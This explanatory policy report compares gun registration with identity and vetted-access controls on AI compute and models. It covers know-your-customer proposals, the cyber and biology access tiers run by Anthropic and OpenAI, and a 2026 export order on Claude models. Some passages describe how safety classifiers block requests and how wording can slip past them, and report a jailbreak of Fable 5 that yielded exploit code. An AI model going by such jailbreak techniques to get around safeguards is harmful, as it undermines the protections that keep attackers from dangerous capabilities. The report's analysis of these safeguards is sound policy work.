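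A cautious buyer therefore has a good reason to keep registering. The application is free, approval now takes only days, and a registered silencer would stay legal under federal law if the policy changed. The buyer still has to submit fingerprints and a photograph and goes on a federal list, which will be a serious drawback to people who fear later confiscation.

The registry has kept growing. It held about 6.5 million silencers on July 1, roughly 6.9 million according to ATF's website when Lickenbrock wrote on October 12, and almost 7.5 million by November 16. The increase of more than half a million in about five weeks doesn't show how many buyers chose to register, because ATF was still finishing applications filed before the policy changed, manufacturers may have kept reporting new stock, and buyers in about 15 states had no choice. A state-by-state count of Form 4s filed after October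 9 would separate voluntary registrations from the rest.

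## Know-your-customer checks on cloud and AI accounts

ATF checks gun buyers itself, but most of the AI checks that companies run or lawmakers have proposed leave the work to the seller. Banks have checked their own customers this way for decades.

### How banks came to check their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law from the early 1970s, requires banks to help the government find criminal money. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the requirements under the law and its later amendments. A bank must identify each customer, find the people who really own or control a corporate customer, rate each customer's risk, investigate risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity. Banks need to find the real owner because a criminal can open an account through a company that exists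 only on paper. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports and enforces the rules, defines an owner as anyone who has substantial control of a company or holds at least 25% of it.

Regulators didn't enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some people split their money into smaller amounts to avoid these reports. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

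Banks pay most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, less than a hundredth of that.

### Egan and Heim's plan for rented computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. Chinese firms that couldn't buy the most advanced US chips under the export controls of October 2022 could still rent time on them.

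Egan and Heim proposed a check on the largest customers only. The trigger would be the total number of calculations a customer had bought, which a provider can work out from its bills:

total operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per chip per second

An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H100s would complete in about 23 days at full speed and somewhat longer in practice. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold for know-your-customer checks at about the level of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached.

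The plan follows the banking rules closely:

| Duty | Cloud provider's version under Egan and Heim's plan |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries |
| Find the real owner | Collect the owners' and key staff's names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers |
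| Rate the risk | Check sanctions and export-control lists, unclear funding, and strong links to a country of concern |
| Watch the account | Look for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, or for more computing than the customer said it needed |
| Report suspicion | Tell the government about customers who match a "high-risk" profile, including those asking for far more computing than leading models need |

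A provider can't always know in advance how much a customer will use. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

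The threshold would soon be outdated, though. Egan and Heim assumed that the computing used for training doubled every six to twelve months, or grew 8 to 64 times in three years. A limit fixed at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have covered many more developers by 2026. They wanted regular reviews for this reason, and because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Some dangerous models are trained with far less computing than any such limit. Egan and Heim mention small models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, which they left to other safeguards.

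Developers could also use structuring, by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers compare customer lists using a technique that reveals only the names on both lists. They warned that antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. They also hoped that a federal rule due to take effect in January 2024, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, would help expose shell companies. In March 2025, the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider would now have to identify their owners itself.

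Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. A seller loses control of a chip once it is sold abroad, while a cloud provider can stop a rental at any time and see how much computing each customer uses. They feared that a ban would send customers to foreign providers, where the US government would see nothing.

### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreigners who rent US servers, because hackers were using those servers for attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024).

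Under the proposal, cloud companies would have had to run a customer identification program covering foreign account holders. Egan and Heim wanted to limit checks to large users of computing, but the 2021 order didn't. Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, so the rule would have affected US customers too.

The AI part applied when a provider knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model able to assist malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm briefing, notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by not asking. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, also a law firm summary, adds that the duty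 covered resellers and that violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

Egan and Heim had expected the burden to fall on a few giants such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but Commerce's version would have applied much more widely. The trade group i2Coalition stressed in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and data centers.

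The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the AI reporting duty, but he had issued the 2021 order on identity checks himself.

### Remote access to chips

Members of Congress have since focused on Chinese companies that rent US chips. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had assumed that selling computing power isn't an export, according to another law-firm briefing, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator McCormick (2025), a sponsor of the Senate version of the bill, said the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses the chips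 remotely.

The Remote Access Security Act would grant that authority. Its House sponsor brought it up on January 12, 2026 under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it that month, and it was awaiting a Senate vote on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). It had apparently not become law by early December, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January.

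The Remote Access Security Act would leave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide later which chips and countries to control. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that voluntary reporting may not work well, since banks mostly ignored even mandatory reporting until someone paid a penalty.

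BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. The interim rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It regulates remote access indirectly, through the supply of chips. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, are exempt.

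This approach relies on BIS's existing power over the movement of goods. It also covers chips already abroad, because the rule treats a change in what a data center does with them as a transfer. BIS presented the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data center or a linked group of them. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of those chips would reach it. At full speed, they would need about ten months to match the computation used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore applies well below the scale that Egan and Heim had in mind, and it is based on the capacity a data center provides, regardless of how the customer uses it.

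Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. Identifying a customer's real owner, a practice borrowed from banking, is therefore a legal duty in at least part of the AI industry. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until January 19. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to fall outside it.

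### What AI developers ask of their own customers

A customer-identification rule for cloud providers covers people who train models, but most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic only send requests to a finished model. No general federal law requires the companies to identify these customers, though the companies have introduced their own checks.

OpenAI began verifying organizations that use its programming interface in April 2025. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. To verify an organization, someone from it submits a government ID from a supported country through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. OpenAI said one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and that not every organization would qualify. Verified organizations can use the most advanced models and some extra features, while unverified customers can still use other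 models. Persona also checks adults whom ChatGPT has wrongly classed as minors.

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users of its Claude models in April 2026. A user may have to photograph a physical government ID and take a live selfie, and the verification company Persona compares the two. Anthropic said it could request this when someone tried to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to decide an appeal. An ID also shows nationality, which mattered in June 2026, when a federal export order covered two of Anthropic's models.

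Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused corporate customers that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. This test is looser than the banking test, which applies to 25% owners, but it has the same purpose.

Know-your-customer checks establish who a customer is and, for companies, who owns the company, but not what the customer is qualified to do. Vetted-access programs for cybersecurity and biology also look at the customer's work.

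### Fraudulent accounts and resale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges between those accounts and Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

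Anthropic said the companies were using distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competitor. Some of the accounts came through services that resell access to Claude, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer might also reach. Anthropic had to find the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing that many behaved alike, whereas a check on each applicant would have looked at them one at a time.

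Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind the accusation. The three competitors' shares of the exchanges also varied widely. DeepSeek, the best known, accounted for less than 1%, which seems too little to explain much of its models' ability.

Anthropic published these figures about two months before it introduced photo ID checks. They show that people could get past ordinary sign-up controls in large numbers, but they are little evidence of how well the newer checks work. A document check with a limit like OpenAI's would at least have made the campaign more expensive, because 24,000 verified organizations would have needed 24,000 different IDs within 90 days.

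Document checks do less to prevent misuse of credentials that are stolen or shared after approval. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it said had used stolen customer credentials to enter its AI services and had sold the access to others, who used it to make abusive images. Checking the real customers more carefully when they signed up wouldn't have stopped the group. Sharing an account inside an organization creates a milder version of the problem, because the provider may have checked only one employee's ID when hundreds of colleagues and automated software use the account.

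Companies also routinely resell access to AI models. Cloud companies sell other developers' models, and thousands of apps send their users' questions to a model through the app maker's account. The developer knows the app maker but usually not the user. Egan and Heim dealt with this for computing power by having providers look into anyone a customer sublet it to. An AI developer could require the same of its resellers, but it would then depend on their honesty, much as ATF depended on the honesty of the police chiefs who signed letters for dealers' machine guns.

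### Privacy and exclusion

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. An ID check can connect those conversations to a legal name, and a government could then ask for both. Anonymous use matters most to people with something to fear, such as dissidents or employees thinking of reporting their employers. The companies say they keep ID data out of model training, which addresses one worry, but a court could still order them to hand over the data.

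Thieves also target stored documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' IDs. Using a specialist such as Persona keeps the images off the AI developer's own systems, but one firm then holds documents from many companies' customers.

Egan and Heim's plan raises fewer privacy problems because it concerns a small number of companies. Those companies already give most of the same information to their banks, and the provider needs only the chip-hours on its bills, not the customer's data or code. The plan's weak point is that the provider can't easily confirm the customer's stated purpose, because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is running. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how the customer wants its chips connected, which tends to differ between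 training a model and running one.

ID checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID, and others live in countries whose documents a company doesn't accept. OpenAI's limit of one organization per ID every 90 days could delay a freelancer who sets up accounts for several clients.

OpenAI can fairly answer that unverified customers can still use most of its models, but that answer gets weaker as more of the useful features require verification. People whom a company turns away can also download an open-weight model without showing identification, which makes exclusion less harmful but also limits what the checks can prevent.

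### Who does the checking

ATF could ask the FBI whether a silencer buyer had a disqualifying conviction. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this, so a person with a long record of computer crime and a genuine passport would pass Anthropic's document check. The AI companies may be better than the gun registry at confirming that applicants are who they claim to be, because Persona compares a live selfie with the ID, while the FBI rarely looked at silencer buyers' fingerprints.

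The larger difference is that an AI company can monitor what customers do after it approves them. ATF didn't learn what an owner did with a silencer unless the police recovered it. Anthropic's sign-up checks let the fraudulent accounts through, but the company caught them by monitoring their use of Claude.

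## Company-run access tiers: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In 2026, AI companies began to consider customers' occupations as well as their identities, because their models had become so good at finding software flaws that the companies wanted to limit full access to some customers.

On April 7, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it to the public. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for its security. Anthropic gave the model to a group of organizations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

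### A head start for defenders

Policy researchers call this approach differential access. A tool that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, so a developer can help defenders by giving them access first. The restrictions depend on how capable the model is. The developer may as well promote a weak model to everybody, because attackers gain little from it and many defenders need encouragement to try it. For a stronger model, the developer would check users and control which capabilities they get. It would limit the strongest models to a few chosen defenders. Even the strongest models should go to some defenders, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or download an open-weight model that is only a little behind.

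Choosing which defenders get access is hard because the developer wants organizations that many people depend on and that can keep a dangerous tool safe. Large software companies and banks usually meet both conditions. A small hospital or a town's water utility may matter just as much to the people it serves but have nobody on staff who could run the model safely, or at all. The programs of 2026 mostly started with large companies and tried to reach hospitals and utilities later, through products and grants.

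### Project Glasswing

Anthropic picked the members itself. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and also gave the model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

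By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements before getting access.

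Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying flaws, reporting them and getting patches out, rather than finding them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The value of a head start depends on the repairs people make during it. In June, the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which means as early as December 2026.

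### How a block works, and how signing in lifts it

Anthropic protected Mythos Preview by not offering it to the public. That was no longer enough in June, when the company began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic then had to restrict some of that model's capabilities instead of withholding the whole model.

Developers do this with classifiers, which are programs that read a user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimate how likely it is that the text falls into a risky category, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model.

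The limit is hard to set because honest questions far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a model gets 100,000 security questions, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will block 95 malicious questions and 4,995 honest ones, so about 98% of the blocked questions will be legitimate. A more lenient classifier would block fewer honest questions but let more malicious ones through.

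Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work. When a vetted customer signs in, the system looks up what Anthropic has approved for that account and applies looser limits to its requests.

Different access tiers can use the same model. Liu's blog post about applying to the program, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 apart from its more permissive safeguards. This makes tiers cheap to run, since the company needs only one set of weights. But the public product also contains the restricted ability, so anyone who can phrase requests so that the classifier misses them gets some of what vetted customers get.

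### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of vetted access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, sets out the terms as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
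| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and didn't need new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews all other applications for that tier together with the US government.

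Individuals go through Anthropic's photo ID check. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for proof of competence. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

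Anthropic takes the customer's word for much of the rest. Red Team applicants attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit what those devices can connect to. Anthropic enforces some rules through the software. An approved customer's administrator must switch on access for particular users. If a customer in Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, exceeds its limit of 75 or 25, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

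Anthropic also considers what kind of organization is applying. An earlier, October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons to reject an applicant, including a main business other than defense, a legal environment in which the organization could be forced to hand over access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. These criteria require judgment, so two reasonable reviewers could disagree about the same applicant.

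Every tier forbids certain activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a separate approval for each service and must not let clients send requests to the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this last rule exists because the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Since August, large business customers have been able to run a security scan with Mythos 5 and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model for anything else.

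Customers in the program must let Anthropic keep records of their use, and by default human reviewers look at activity that its automated systems flag. But organizations already exempt from record-keeping for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption. Anthropic is developing an alternative for such customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organizations would store the records in cloud systems they control.

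Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove a customer for serving clients without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and use the public models in the meantime. The help page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI adopted a similar design in a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as a framework based on identity and trust. According to The Decoder, OpenAI split access into three levels in May 2026: the public model with ordinary restrictions, the same model with relaxed filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refused far fewer requests and was available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

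The program now governs Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and its two vetted tiers are called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The current help page from OpenAI shows how the tiers apply to different models:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
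| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Blue customers get looser limits on the older general models but not on the newest ones. If OpenAI keeps this pattern, the looser limits will trail the best available model by about a generation, which amounts to a staged release. OpenAI makes one exception for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, where Blue users get fewer refusals if their organization also has Red approval.

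Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. The last criterion favors organizations with many users or customers.

Approved customers must also turn on the looser safeguards, and in the API they must do so for each request. OpenAI further restricts GPT-6 Cyber to requests from internet addresses it has listed for each customer, so a thief with a stolen access key would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

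Customers can't resell their access or build it into products for others. Approval doesn't exempt them from record-keeping, and a project with such an exemption needs a separate safety-processing setup before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. The help page contains no procedure for withdrawing access from a customer who breaks the rules. OpenAI can end access by retiring a model, and it will retire the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on February 1, 2027.

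### Biology is harder

Both companies have extended the idea to biology. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, to selected users, and Liu mentions that Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program as well as its security program. Anthropic keeps the two programs separate, so a customer with the highest cyber clearance still faces the ordinary limits on biology.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, proposed a way to draw the lines. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test questions, which the team sorted into three groups:

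| Group | Questions | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as how to get live high-risk pathogens | 249 | Nobody among general users; developers should also leave the material out of training data |
| Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology, both harmless topics and common knowledge about risky ones | 144 | Everyone |

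The third group matters because a model that refuses every question containing "virus" would pass a test of only dangerous questions. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to agree on the boundaries, because otherwise someone can put the same question to several models and get an answer from whichever one doesn't refuse.

The middle group depends on verification, but a university can confirm that a person works in its virology laboratory without knowing what that person plans to do with a protocol. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the risk depends on the user's intent and access to a laboratory as well as on the model, and that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. They also suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better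 questions and can judge the answers. A credential check therefore admits some of the people a model could help most, whether they intend to do good or harm. The check is still worth keeping because most would-be attackers have no laboratory post, but it does less to stop the few who do.

Leaving dangerous material out of training can be partly undone. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Evo 2 is one of many specialized biology tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so no company controls who uses them.

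### The leak of April 2026

The clearest known failure of a vetted program is the unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, and had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Fortune (2026) added that one member worked for an outside contractor. The contractor's access was probably what let the group in, since a guessed address shouldn't have been enough without valid credentials.

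Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. That wording suggests the company's monitoring hadn't already caught the group. Tech Brew (2026) noted that these outsiders had access to the model before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's cyber defense agency, did.

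Anthropic's vetting of partners was beside the point here, because the group never applied. It came in through a supplier. Every additional organization with access, whether partner or supplier, is another possible way in, and small risks add up quickly:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per holder)^(number of holders)

Project Glasswing grew from 50 organizations to the 200 it had after June. If each organization had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, that growth would raise the chance of at least one leak from 40% to 87%. The 1% is invented for illustration.

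The group had only hosted access, so Anthropic could at least close the route, but that would not have helped if the weights had leaked.

Reported harm from the restricted models has been small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with the controls working, but Mythos had few users during those months, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

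### Who gets left out

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Because security firms compete, selective access affects their business as well as public safety. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April, while smaller rivals outside the program did not.

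Anthropic's initial spending supports the criticism. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing members and related participants, several of them among the richest companies in the world, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Help for smaller organizations came later. A $15 million program, which StateScoop noted was separate from Glasswing, offered state and local governments credits for the public models. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and in October it announced free scans of open-source projects with its strongest models.

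Anthropic's main defense is that it chose members by how many people an attack on them would hurt. Large companies rightly do well on that test because a flaw in a common operating system also puts hospitals and small towns at risk, and a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation reaches people outside Glasswing. Since October, individuals such as volunteer maintainers have also been able to apply for Defense Access to the Mythos models. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

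These answers don't settle who should decide. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing's 200 members were at most 0.1% of that number. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be the best home for such work. In December it was still making the decisions itself, with the US government involved in the top tier, much as the White House had a say in who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

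### Trusted partners and the registry's special classes

The gun registry also has privileged holders, the police forces and dealers who can still get new machine guns. In both systems, safety depends on how well these holders are supervised.

Anthropic is better placed to monitor use than ATF, which has to rely on increasingly rare inspections of dealers. But Anthropic gives up some of this advantage where it has agreed not to keep records of a partner's use. Monitoring also depends on knowing who is using the account. The police chiefs who signed false letters for dealers and the contractor in the Mythos leak were already trusted insiders, and checking applicants no longer helps at that point.

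## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic largely decided who could use its strongest models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

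### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Officials knew about the launch in advance. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they hadn't objected.

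That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to the Mythos models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios.

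The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12, mostly about how much Anthropic knew when it declined to withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware.

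The order itself, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### The stated reason and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick required an individual license for any export of the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but didn't describe the evidence for it. Anthropic concluded from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted the order.

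Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

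Anthropic ran these tests itself, but at least one outside expert reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. But Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

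If Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep the exploit from anyone. Officials may have worried more about what else the same trick could unlock. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Herrera and Nolan describe a different worry, about who had access. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, but the company then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already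 pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). This explanation fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. The order was probably caused by both a list of partners that officials no longer trusted and a jailbreak that gave them a reason to act that week.

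### The legal tools

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had first completed the statute's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

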